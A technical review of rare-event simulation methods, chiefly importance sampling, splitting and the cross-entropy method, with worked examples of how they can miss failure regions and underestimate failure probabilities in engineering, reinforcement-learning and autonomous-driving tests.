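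Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, argue that the variance calculated from the sample is an unsound test of whether the estimate has converged. They prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every system and proposal, by which the calculated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. Some problems need far more draws than that, so the test must sometimes pass before the estimate has converged. The sample size in the theorem is far too large to reach in practice (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also show the flaw at practical sample sizes, with draws of 100 fair-coin tosses reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The calculated standard deviation stayed fairly small for up to a million draws and misrepresented the actual error.

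Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the heaviest draw's share of the total weight instead, and continuing to sample until that share is below, say, 1 percent. This check detects many bad proposals, but they give a counterexample in which half of the target probability sits on one point that the proposal almost never produces. The check fails in the same way on the two-region system. If the engineer applies it to the weights of the failures, the system passes after about 1,100 draws, and the effective sample size also looks acceptable. Any check that uses only the draws will have this problem, because the draws are the same whether or not the second region exists.

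Overlooking a region does no harm if the region is improbable enough. Suppose that the second region lies below −6 instead. It contributes only 0.003 percent of the failure probability, yet by the variance formula the engineer would still need about 2 × 10¹⁶ draws, almost entirely because of failures that could safely be ignored. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that a proposal therefore need not always cover every region. However, the engineer must know something about a region to judge that it is negligible.

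Taking some of the draws from ordinary conditions is a partial safeguard. If these draws make up a tenth of the proposal, no weight can exceed 10, so the method never needs more than ten times as many draws as plain Monte Carlo. This rules out the 1.8 × 10¹⁷ in the table. It doesn't help an engineer who stops at 450 draws, because only 45 of them come from ordinary conditions, where a failure below −4.2 has a probability of about one in 75,000.

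### How many samples a proposal needs

The number of draws needed depends on how far the proposal is from the ideal one, which is often measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a disturbance x that causes a failure, let r(x) be its density under the ideal proposal divided by its density under the actual one. The KL divergence D is the average of log r(x) over all failures, weighted by their ordinary probabilities. It is zero when the two proposals are identical and large when the actual proposal rarely produces the disturbances that typically cause failures.

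Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that log r(x) varies little across failures. With many fewer draws, the estimate is very probably too low. For plain Monte Carlo, r(x) is 1/p at every failure, so exp(D) is 1/p, or about 32,000 for the system that fails only above 4. For the proposal centered at 4, D is 1.46 and exp(D) is 4.3. These figures give only the rough scale of the sample needed. In both cases, an error of 10 percent takes roughly a hundred times as many draws.

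*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a short argument for why the required sample size grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. Importance sampling starts with n equally weighted draws from the proposal and changes their weights to represent the target. The most extreme change puts all the weight on one draw, and the KL divergence of those weights from equal weights is log n. If the KL divergence of the target from the proposal is greater than log n, n draws are too few to represent the target.

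The condition on log r(x) matters in the system with two failure regions. There, D for the proposal centered at 4 is 11.4, so exp(D) is only about 85,000. The required sample size in the table is vastly larger because D averages over two very different groups of failures. About 70 percent of the failures have a small r(x), and the other 30 percent have an r(x) above 10¹⁵.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the exponential rule with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which failures may become rarer and the number of disturbances may grow, and they call the estimate consistent if its ratio to the true p tends to 1. Let Y be a random failure, drawn from the ideal proposal. Then the estimate is consistent if and only if

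r(Y)/n tends to 0 in probability

So n must become much larger than r(x) for nearly all failures, weighted by probability. In the two-region system this requires far more than 10¹⁵ draws, which agrees with the table. For plain Monte Carlo, r(Y) is always 1/p, so the expected number of failures, np, must grow without limit.

Beh and colleagues then apply the condition to normal disturbances and a failure region with a single flat boundary. They choose the normal proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal. As failures become rarer, D approaches 0.42 instead of growing, so the estimate is consistent as long as n grows, however slowly. Plain Monte Carlo requires n to grow faster than 1/p. It is not known whether the same improvement holds for failure regions of other shapes.

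Beh and colleagues end their paper with a warning about this same proposal. With a threshold of 4, it has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. Such a narrow bell curve falls off much faster than the ordinary one, so a draw well beyond the threshold can have an enormous weight, and the estimate has infinite variance. Under plain Monte Carlo, all the weights are 1. Beh and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not proved, that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to converge. The conjecture concerns only the proposal with the smallest KL divergence. The wider proposal in the example, with a standard deviation of 1, gives an estimate with finite variance and keeps its advantage. A proposal that is slightly too wide is therefore safer than one that is slightly too narrow. Even if the conjecture is true, plain Monte Carlo is no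 use to an engineer who can do only a thousand runs and wants to measure a one-in-a-million failure.

### Ways to build a proposal

*Exponential tilting* multiplies the ordinary density f(x) by exp(bx) and rescales it to integrate to 1. A positive b makes large disturbances more common. For a standard normal distribution, tilting moves the mean to b without changing the spread, so the proposal centered at 4 is a tilt with b = 4. The weight is a constant times exp(−bx), which falls as x increases, so no failure can weigh more than one exactly at the threshold of 4.

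With several disturbances, x and b are vectors and the engineer also has to choose a direction. Engineers usually center the proposal on a *dominating point*, the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. For a storm drain, this could be the most probable sequence of downpours that overfills a tank. Tilting keeps the weights bounded on the far side of a flat boundary through that point. If some failures lie on the near side, the engineer needs another dominating point for them. Arief and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the disturbances and the failure region, a mixture with one tilted component for each dominating point has a relative variance that grows only polynomially as failures become exponentially rarer.

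The guarantee requires all of the dominating points. Deo and Murthy warn that finding them can require solving difficult optimization problems, and that there may be a great many when the cost function is complicated or there are more than a few disturbances. Li and colleagues add that in high dimensions it is hard to verify that a single point dominates, and that if it doesn't, the method can do worse than plain Monte Carlo. The tilt must also point in the right direction. Under a formula from Beh and colleagues, for a flat boundary four standard deviations away, exp(D) is almost three times as large as it needs to be when the tilt is 20 degrees off, and more than 80 times as large when it is 45 degrees off.

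Heavy tails rule out tilting. If the probability of large disturbances falls more slowly than exponentially, f(x) times exp(bx) has an infinite total for every positive b, so it can't be rescaled into a distribution. Heavy tails also change the typical failure. A very wet hour usually consists of many fairly wet intervals when tails are light, but usually contains one extreme cloudburst when they are heavy. Proposals for heavy-tailed problems therefore often mix in occasional "big jumps", as Arief and colleagues note.

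The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal from simulations. The engineer picks a family of distributions, such as all normal ones, and searches for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. Since failures are too rare to fit directly, the search proceeds in stages: run the system, fit the family to the worst runs, draw new runs from the fitted distribution, and repeat until the worst runs are failures. For the system with two failure regions, the best normal distribution has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 4.0. It covers both regions and needs about 1,800 draws for an error of 10 percent. But the search may not find this distribution, because it can drop a failure region at an early stage if no near misses lead toward that region. Arief and colleagues warn that the result is then the same undetected underestimate.

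Fitting the proposal is harder in high dimensions. A normal distribution over 4,000 inputs, for example, has about 8 million variances and covariances. One sampler that Li and colleagues tested avoids fitting them all by adjusting the proposal in only eight directions, and it worked well apart from occasional very large errors. If the disturbances have heavy tails, the proposal family must have them too, because the weights of a normal proposal would grow without limit far from its center.

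*Self-structuring transformations*, developed by Deo and Murthy, remove the need to search for a proposal. The engineer draws disturbances under ordinary conditions and stretches them, the largest component by the full factor and smaller ones by less. With a stretch factor of 2 and a cost that grows in proportion to the disturbances, the pair (9, 1) becomes (18, 1.23). The weight follows from the ordinary density and the amount of stretching. Moderately bad and extremely bad outcomes usually arise from similar combinations of disturbances, so stretching the moderate ones produces extreme ones. The method works for both light and heavy tails, and the engineer has only one number to tune however many disturbances there are. But the weight still depends on every disturbance, and the guarantees assume a fixed number of them. The method also relies on extreme failures resembling milder ones, and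 the failures that worry engineers most may not.

*Splitting*, also called subset simulation, uses no weights. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, such as the water passing 1 foot, then 2 feet, then 3:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(failure, given the last level)

Splitting might divide a one-in-a-million failure into six levels, each with a one-in-ten probability of being reached from the one before. If the runs at each level were independent, 5,400 runs per level would give a relative error of 10 percent, for a total of about 32,000 runs instead of the 100 million needed without splitting. To start runs from a level, the engineer copies the runs that reached it and varies them. Because the copies resemble one another, more runs are needed in practice, and Arief and colleagues know of no proof of efficiency that takes this into account.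 Splitting can work with many disturbances if the copies are varied effectively. It gains little when one heavy-tailed disturbance can take the system from normal operation to failure in a single step, because there is no intermediate level at which to copy the run.

Arief and colleagues propose a way to guard against missed failure regions. It applies when larger disturbances are never safer, so that if a certain amount of rain at each step caused no spill, less rain would not have caused one either. Every safe run then shows that all milder versions of its disturbances are safe too. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains everything not yet proved safe, find the dominating points of that region, and estimate its probability. The result is an upper limit on p, which may be loose but doesn't depend on having found every failure.

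### Disturbances that act over many steps

In a control problem, a new disturbance arrives at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. In Chapman and colleagues' drainage example, 20 random amounts of runoff arrive in an hour, and an hourly average of 16 cubic feet per second is 5.4 of the average's standard deviations above the mean. If the hourly average is treated as normal, this has a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so plain Monte Carlo would need about 3 billion simulated hours to estimate it. Raising the mean of every draw to 16 shifts each draw by 1.2 of its own standard deviations and reduces the number of hours to about 600.

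A shift chosen in advance is rarely the best proposal for a system that reacts to what happens. Let V be the probability that a run will end in failure, given the current state and time. The ideal proposal multiplies the ordinary density of each possible disturbance by V at the state it leads to, and divides by V at the current state. The weight at each step is then

V(current state)/V(next state)

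When the engineer multiplies these weights over a whole run, every V cancels except the first, which is p, and the last, which is 1 because the run has failed. Every run therefore has a weight of exactly p. But this proposal requires knowing the failure probability from every state at every time, which is much more than the engineer set out to learn.

Finding the ideal proposal is itself a control problem, in which the sampler steers the disturbances towards failure. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (2025) derives this equivalence for systems driven by continuous random noise. *Importance sampling for rare events and some pathologies of the exit problem* (Hartmann, 2023) shows that, for one class of averages, the ideal sampler minimizes the cost of the run plus a penalty on the square of the steering it applies. *Importance Sampling for Event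 Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) mentions recent work that learns such samplers with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method for training controllers.

An approximate solution can be much worse than it looks because its errors multiply over the run. Hartmann gives a bound on the relative error that grows exponentially with the squared error in the push times the length of the run. Suppose that the disturbances are normal and the proposal's mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations at every step. The effective sample size then falls by 18 percent over 20 steps, and by a factor of nearly half a billion over 2,000 steps.

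Sanz-Alonso and Wang describe the same collapse in terms of dimension. Unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, one draw ends up with nearly all the weight. They also point out that many high-dimensional problems depend on only a few variables. This is why Li and colleagues could handle 4,000 inputs, and why Hartmann could simulate a butane molecule in water, a 16,224-dimensional system, by pushing on a single angle of the molecule.

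The best proposal also changes with the policy, because V depends on the policy. Suppose a revised policy eliminates the failures above 4 in the earlier example but causes new ones below −3.9. It fails about 50 percent more often than the old policy, yet an engineer who kept the proposal centered at 4 would see no failures and estimate the failure probability as zero. A search for the safest policy would then favor policies whose failures the proposal doesn't sample.

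Deo and Murthy address this by updating the proposal during the search. The engineer finds a rough solution with a small sample, builds a new proposal for that solution, and then solves the problem more precisely with a larger sample, starting from the previous solution. Early mistakes waste little computation because the first samples are small.

### How much of the 1/α growth can disappear

With plain Monte Carlo, the number of samples needed to estimate CVaR grows at least in proportion to 1/α. Deo and Murthy state that, with a suitable proposal, it grows more slowly than 1/α^δ for any positive δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, making α a thousand times smaller would multiply the number of samples by about 2 instead of 1,000. The result also holds when searching for the decision with the lowest CVaR, if the engineer updates the proposal as described. In one portfolio problem at α = 0.01, about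 550 samples from such a proposal were as effective as 8,000 plain Monte Carlo samples.

The result holds under either of two sets of conditions. Exponential tilting requires light-tailed disturbances, a proposal that covers the dominating points, and a cost for which larger disturbances are never safer. Storm drains may come close to meeting the last condition, since more runoff generally means higher water. A flexible spacecraft may not, because a vibration frequency can be too high or too low. Self-structuring transformations allow heavy tails, but they require the density to follow a regular pattern far from the center and the cost to grow like a fixed power of the disturbances. This excludes costs that level off, such as the total loss of a vehicle. In both cases, the result holds only when α is small enough, and the theorem doesn't give a threshold.

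### Three requirements

To use importance sampling, one must be able to choose the sampling distribution, know the weights, and know where failures lie. An engineer with a simulator can choose any distribution of disturbances, but a doctor can't make a rare drug reaction more common among patients. An analyst who weights data already collected has to accept the distribution that produced them.

Calculating the weights requires the density under ordinary conditions as well as under the proposal. If an engineer believes severe storms are half as common as they are, every simulated severe storm gets half the weight it should have, and simulating more storms will not correct the estimate.

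Engineers can learn where failures lie from the system's equations, from near misses, or from a direct search like the one that found the spacecraft's worst combination of parameters. They could center a proposal distribution on that combination and estimate how probable such cases are, as long as the controller stays the same. But the search would not show whether the spacecraft has other failure regions.

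## Experiments that estimate rare failures inside a simulator

If a sampling method misses a failure region, its own samples won't reveal the omission, so any check must be independent of the method. An obvious check is to run the simulator under ordinary conditions millions or billions of times, count the failures, and compare the result with the faster method's estimate.

The need for such a reference answer limits how rare the failures can be. Ten billion plain runs can measure a failure probability to within 10 percent only if it is above one in 100 million. At one second per run, they would take one processor about 300 years. Researchers therefore tend to test their methods on systems that are very fast to simulate or that fail fairly often.

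When a method's estimate matches the reference, the comparison shows how many runs of that simulator the method saves. It doesn't show the failure rate in the real world, because the weights correct only for the change in sampling. If the simulator has the wrong physics or the wrong distribution of disturbances, the estimate and the reference will both have the same error.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker policies

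Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied two kinds of simulated system, each controlled by a neural network that had learned by trial and error. One was a humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting posture, and a run failed if its head dropped below a set height. The other was a car on a randomly generated track, and a run failed if the car hit a wall. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid still fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 330,000 ordinary runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than were used in training.

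The cross-entropy method and splitting would not have helped much, since both work their way towards failure through near misses, and Uesato and colleagues used only a record of whether each run failed. They turned instead to earlier versions of the same policy, which had failed far more often. The procedure is as follows:

1. During training, record the starting condition of every run, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the policy was using, and whether the run failed.
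2. Train a second neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability that the finished policy fails from starting condition x.
3. To find a failure, draw a batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and run the policy only from the one with the highest f(x). Repeat with new batches until the policy fails.
4. To estimate the failure probability, draw a starting condition and accept it with probability √f(x). Run the policy from each accepted start, and give each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x).

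Making a prediction costs almost nothing compared with running the simulator, so the engineer can afford to reject most starting conditions.

The rule uses a square root because the engineer controls only the start of each run, and chance also affects the outcome. Even a fairly safe start therefore fails occasionally. Sampling in proportion to f(x) would select these starts too rarely, and their rare failures would have very large weights. With the square root, a start that fails a quarter of the time gets 50 times as many runs as an equally common start that fails once in 10,000, instead of 2,500 times as many. If the start fully determined the outcome, f(x) would be 0 or 1, and the rule would match the ideal proposal, which samples only failures.

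This approach assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to the finished one. Suppose the failure probability is the product of the start's difficulty and the policy's weakness. A version that fails 1,000 times as often then provides information about difficult starts 1,000 times as fast. Errors in estimating the policy's weakness do no harm, because they multiply every prediction by the same number, which changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proposal distribution. But if late training removes the old kinds of failure and introduces a new kind, the predictor has no examples of it to learn from. Uesato and colleagues accept that their approach would be insufficient in that case.

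Results from a simpler method show that the assumption can be wrong. This method re-ran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. For the typical humanoid policy, it found a fall after about 10,000 runs. For one of the five humanoid policies, however, none of those starting conditions still caused a fall. That policy did fall from other starting conditions, but finding one took 220,000 runs.

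### Finding one failure and estimating how often failures happen

Search and estimation gave very different savings. The search figures below are medians over five policies for each system. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true probability.

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
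| Find a crash (car) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198-fold |
| Find a fall (humanoid) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the crash probability | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14-fold |
| Estimate the fall probability | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34-fold |

A search for failures can stop at the first one it finds, but estimating the failure rate requires sampling every important kind of failure in reasonable proportion. Quoting only the 3,100 figure would therefore greatly overstate how much easier it had become to measure the humanoid's safety. Computing time also fell by less than the number of runs. Finding a fall took 77 hours on average with plain sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall saving was 61-fold.

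Uesato and colleagues argue that the estimation results show good coverage of all the failures, because the variance would be very large if the proposal badly neglected any of them. The true variance would be large, but the variance measured in a sample can easily be small anyway. Their reference answers, which took 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, are better evidence. Even so, the test is lenient. An estimate within a factor of three of the true probability counts as a success, so a method that always missed half of the falls, and therefore reported half the true probability, would pass. Uesato and colleagues report that the results are not very sensitive to the choice of factor.

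They also warn that if the predictor rates some dangerous starts as safe, a limited sample will often give too low a failure probability. Training on weaker policies offers some protection because it tends to make the predictions too pessimistic, and for the humanoid they used a network that predicts more failures for unfamiliar starts. An engineer can also run plain Monte Carlo alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation. This guards against wasted computation more than against underestimates, because when failures are too rare for plain Monte Carlo to find any, the engineer must still rely on the predictor.

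The practical benefit is clearest when choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. With plain sampling, 36 of the 50 never fell during the evaluation, so an engineer could only pick one of those 36 at random. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates instead gave a policy that fell less than a third as often.

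### Real cars in virtual traffic

In work published in *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues tested the idea with real autonomous cars in simulated traffic. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, they drove the cars on two test tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway, while a computer generated virtual traffic around them. Neural networks controlled the virtual drivers. The researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from the driving data and trained the networks on the dangerous moments that remained, such as another driver running a red light. This exposed the autonomous car, in a short drive, to situations it would rarely meet on the road.

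The university puts the saving at 99.99 percent of test miles, a factor of 10,000, although in its headline it claims a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. It also says that ordinary road testing would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to encounter such situations repeatedly. A 99.99 percent saving would reduce that to between tens of thousands and tens of millions of miles.

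Testing a real car in simulated traffic removes one source of error, because engineers don't have to simulate the car's sensors, software or brakes. A crash with a virtual driver who runs a red light is enough to identify a failure. To estimate a crash rate from such crashes, engineers also need to know how often real drivers behave that way, which they can't learn from any amount of track testing.

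### Training a policy on its worst runs

Feng suggests that the same artificial traffic could speed up training as well as testing. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues had already tried something similar with simulated systems in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They found that concentrating on bad outcomes can prevent a policy from learning at all.

In one example, a policy must navigate a maze. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in one run out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route gives the better average score, but the long route gives the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

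The standard method of minimizing CVaR runs the current policy 400 times and keeps the worst 20 runs. It then makes the actions in those runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run fell beyond the edge of the tail. Early in training, most runs wander until they lose all 32 points. The worst 20 runs then have the same score, so none of them is beyond the edge of the tail and the policy doesn't change. Up to half of the runs in a batch took the long route, but they never appeared among the worst 20, so the method never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a quarter of all runs share the same worst score, the chance that the policy improves at any point in the next million updates is below one in 10 million.

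Their remedy has two parts. Training starts with all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5 percent over the first 80 percent of training. The cross-entropy method also changes the maze so that guards appear more often and impose larger penalties, with weights to correct for the change. With only the gradual narrowing, the policy learned the short route, because that route has a better average. With only the added guards, it stayed stuck as before. With both, it learned the long route.

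They also trained a policy to follow an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4 percent of runs, and measured CVaR at α = 0.01. Their method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 percent compared with the alternatives, whereas the standard risk-averse method did worse than a method that ignored risk. In a third test, the policy decided how many computer servers to rent. The standard risk-averse policy rented eight at all times, while the new one kept five and added more when demand peaked.

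The guard appears in one run out of five, so these experiments provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. They do show that a designer can have plenty of bad runs and still learn the wrong policy from them. The designer also cannot reliably estimate CVaR from the weighted training runs, because Greenberg and colleagues limited every weight to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. A condition that the sampler makes 20 times as common should get a weight of 1/20, but the limit raises it to 1/5.

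The sampler also has to adapt as the policy changes. Once the policy in the maze avoided the guard, guards no longer affected the score, and the sampler drifted back towards ordinary conditions. Greenberg and colleagues always drew a fifth of the runs from ordinary conditions, partly so that the sampler could detect whether other conditions had become more dangerous.

Pieraccini and Vanzan (2026), in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, use an approximate cost model that takes little compute to find the tail of the cost distribution again after every change to the design. They draw a disturbance from the ordinary distribution and calculate its approximate cost. They run the full simulation only if that cost could belong to the worst fraction α. Every disturbance that passes has the same weight, w, the probability of passing.

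With plain sampling, the average squared size of the terms that guide the search grows in proportion to 1/α. The new method reduces this factor to w/α, where w is the fraction of disturbances that its filter lets through. At α = 0.01, a filter that lets through 2 percent of disturbances would reduce the factor from 100 to 2. Pieraccini and Vanzan prove that their algorithm converges and report substantial savings in numerical experiments.

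The filter can be guaranteed to miss nothing in the tail if the cheap model's error for each disturbance x is known to be at most e(x). The true cost is then at most the approximate cost plus e(x), and the true VaR is at least the VaR of the lower bound on cost, which is the approximate cost minus e(x). A disturbance whose highest possible cost is below the lowest possible VaR can't be in the tail, so the engineer can safely skip it. With a larger error bound, more disturbances pass the filter and it saves less computation. This guarantee is similar to the upper limit that Arief and colleagues derive from runs already proved safe, and both require some advance knowledge of the system. A neural network trained on the failures of weaker policies has no such error bound.

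### Estimates that agree with one another and are wrong

Without a bound of that kind, engineers often judge an estimate by repeating the whole procedure and checking how much the answers vary. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) give an example in which this check is misleading. Their test problem has two random inputs and three failure regions, and raising a threshold makes failures rarer and the third region easier to miss. They ran an existing version of the cross-entropy method and their own version 50 times each, and used 100 million plain samples as the reference.

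| Threshold | Existing method: error of the average | Existing method: spread between repeats | New method: error of the average | New method: spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2% | 61% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

As failures became rarer, the existing method's estimates became less accurate even as they agreed more closely with one another. At the highest threshold, they agreed to within about 7 percent, so an engineer without the reference would have had no reason to doubt them. Gao and Karniadakis explain that the method's draws did not reach the third region. The method builds its proposal from a fixed number of components, here three. Using six increased the error at the highest threshold to 31 percent.

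Their own method begins with a heavy-tailed proposal, which scatters draws widely, and gradually replaces it with a more concentrated one. It starts with 20 components and discards unneeded ones. Its estimate was still off by 8 percent at the highest threshold, but the spread across repeated runs grew with the error, which gave at least some warning. The advantage of heavy tails fades in high dimensions, as Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge, because nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell that widely scattered draws miss.

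Other tests used more realistic systems. One simulated a structure shaken by random ground motion, with a reference from 10 billion plain runs. At the highest threshold, the average of 50 estimates came within 0.01 percent of the reference. This was partly luck, because the estimates had a spread of 16 percent, which gives their average a standard error of about 2 percent. Another test simulated a heated plate whose conductivity varied randomly from place to place, and which failed if part of it became too hot. The failure probability was about one in 2 million. The new method estimated it with a spread of 3.5 percent from roughly 4,000 simulations, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 1.7 billion for the same spread.

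A saving that large also means that plain sampling would have taken too many runs to provide a reference. Gao and Karniadakis instead took the reference for the plate from repeated runs of subset simulation, the splitting method. Agreement between the two methods shows that they found the same failures, but they would also agree if both had missed the same region.

A method can badly underestimate the failure probability even when there is only one failure region with a simple shape. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, used a system that fails when the scaled sum of its random inputs is above 3.5. Its failure probability is 0.000233 for any number of inputs. An older method, which combines splitting with importance sampling and relies on a single proposal with a fixed spread, gave estimates of 0.00011 with 40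 inputs, 0.0000027 with 60, and 5.6 in a trillion with 80. The last estimate is about 42 million times too low, but its reported spread was 50 percent, from which a reader would expect a rough estimate and not an error of that size.

Their own method, *subset adaptive importance sampling*, moves towards failure in stages as splitting does, but with several proposals at once. At each stage it assigns every promising draw to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then uses the cross-entropy method to refit each proposal to its own draws. This helps keep the proposals from all converging on the same region. The final estimate reuses the draws from every stage. With 80 inputs, it estimated a failure probability of 0.000252, about 8 percent too high, with a spread of 5 percent. It took 3,000 draws from each of five proposals at each of seven to nine stages, somewhat over 100,000 draws in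 all. Plain Monte Carlo with that many draws would have had a relative error of nearly 20 percent, so at this failure rate and dimension the improvement is useful but not dramatic.

Helal and Elvira also tested a system with four failure regions and a failure probability of 0.000064. A competing method with several proposals found only two of the regions. With four proposals, their method found all four, with an error of about 4.5 percent. With two proposals, the error was 34 percent, because the proposals covered the most likely failures at the expense of the rest. An engineer therefore needs at least as many proposals as there are failure regions. The number of regions is known in a test problem like this one, but on a new system the only option is to use more proposals than seem necessary.

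*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language model outputs, where the rare event might be an AI agent deleting a database. The proposal is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often without departing too far from the original. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most tests used a harmless event, the appearance of a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in the output, because its probability is easy to check. The original model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, so adding up the target token's probabilities, and stopping if it appears, gives a reference answer even when it never does. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was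 on average over 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, counting the computation used to train the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, they were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability 95 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also warn that the effective sample size can look adequate even when the copy misses whole families of outputs in which the event occurs.

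### An upper limit that allows for missed failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, look for a limit that holds even if the sampler has overlooked some failures. They start from a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe, and ask how often a more detailed simulator fails from within that set. A statistical model learns from trial runs where the failures seem to lie. The proposal then mixes draws from that area with draws from the ordinary distribution. With 85 percent of the draws ordinary, the largest possible weight is about 1.18. For N runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is

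weighted average + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample, W is the largest possible weight, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. The last term is what allows for failures that the sample doesn't contain.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that had to keep its height within a certain range. With a million runs and δ set to one in a million, the method gave a limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a reference of 0.0137 from 100 million plain runs. The statistical model missed some of the failures, but the limit is still valid.

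But a failure probability of 0.0137 is more than one in a hundred, and the formula is much less useful for rare failures. At 95 percent confidence and with W = 1.18, its last term alone is about 10/N, so certifying that failures are rarer than one in a million would take at least 10 million runs, even if none of them failed. By the rule of three, 3 million plain runs without a failure would be enough. The method improves on plain sampling when failures are common enough to appear in the sample, but it can't certify rare ones with fewer runs because it relies on no assumptions about regions that haven't been sampled.

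The limit also holds only for the simulator that produced the runs. In another test, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car that must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. They calculated the safe starting states assuming the car could slow down by 8 meters per second every second, which is typical of hard braking. When they lowered this figure to 3 in the simulator, the failure probability within the supposedly safe set rose from zero to 0.00845, or about one in 118. The sampling method estimated this new probability efficiently. But if a real car on a wet road could manage only 2, even more of those starting states would end in a collision, and simulated runs at 3 would not reveal this, however many there were.

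## Comparisons of simulators with the real world

A simulator of a city's storm drains can give the wrong failure probability for three reasons. Its distribution of disturbances may be wrong, as when heavy rain is more common in the city than in the model. Its dynamics may be wrong outside the conditions engineers used to calibrate it, for example if the flow equations hold in ordinary storms but not when the pipes are full. Or it may omit a cause of failure, such as a branch that blocks the outlet.

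All of these errors can go undetected through a long comparison with reality. Engineers adjust a simulator until it matches their measurements, and nearly all of the measurements come from ordinary conditions. A year of records might include thousands of hours of light rain but no fifty-year storm. Engineers would need data from rare, extreme conditions to correct the simulator there, but they turned to a simulator because they lacked that data.

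### A small error in the disturbances

Suppose a simulator draws a disturbance from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the real standard deviation is 1.1. The simulated probabilities of common disturbances will be nearly right, but the relative error grows quickly for larger, rarer ones.

| Disturbance exceeds | Simulator (1.0) | Reality (1.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 1.1 |
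| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 6 in 10¹⁶ | 1,800 in 10¹⁶ | 280 |

An engineer with 50 measurements could easily overlook the difference, because a standard deviation calculated from 50 measurements is typically off by about 10 percent. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's failure probability. If the system fails above 4, 45,000 draws from a proposal centered there estimate the simulator's probability of 3.2 in 100,000 to within 1 percent, but the real probability is 14 in 100,000.

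Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured how misleading this precision can be. The variance of a simulated failure probability has two parts:

total variance = variance from fitting the disturbances to limited data + variance from the limited number of runs

A failure probability estimated by simulation has error from fitting the disturbance distribution to limited records and error from using a finite number of runs. More runs reduce only the second error, and the usual confidence interval accounts only for that error. Huang and colleagues tested this interval on the probability that a standard normal disturbance exceeds 5, which is about 3 in 10 million. They fitted the mean and standard deviation to a set of records, estimated the probability with 10,000 importance samples, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The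 95 percent interval contained the true probability in only 1.8 percent of repetitions with 100 records, and in 19 percent with 10,000 records.

One remedy is to generate many other parameter values that the same data collection process could have produced, and to recalculate the failure probability for each. Reweighting the old runs to match the new parameters makes new runs unnecessary. The resulting intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, but they were 160 times as wide as the usual ones with 100 records and 8 times as wide with 10,000.

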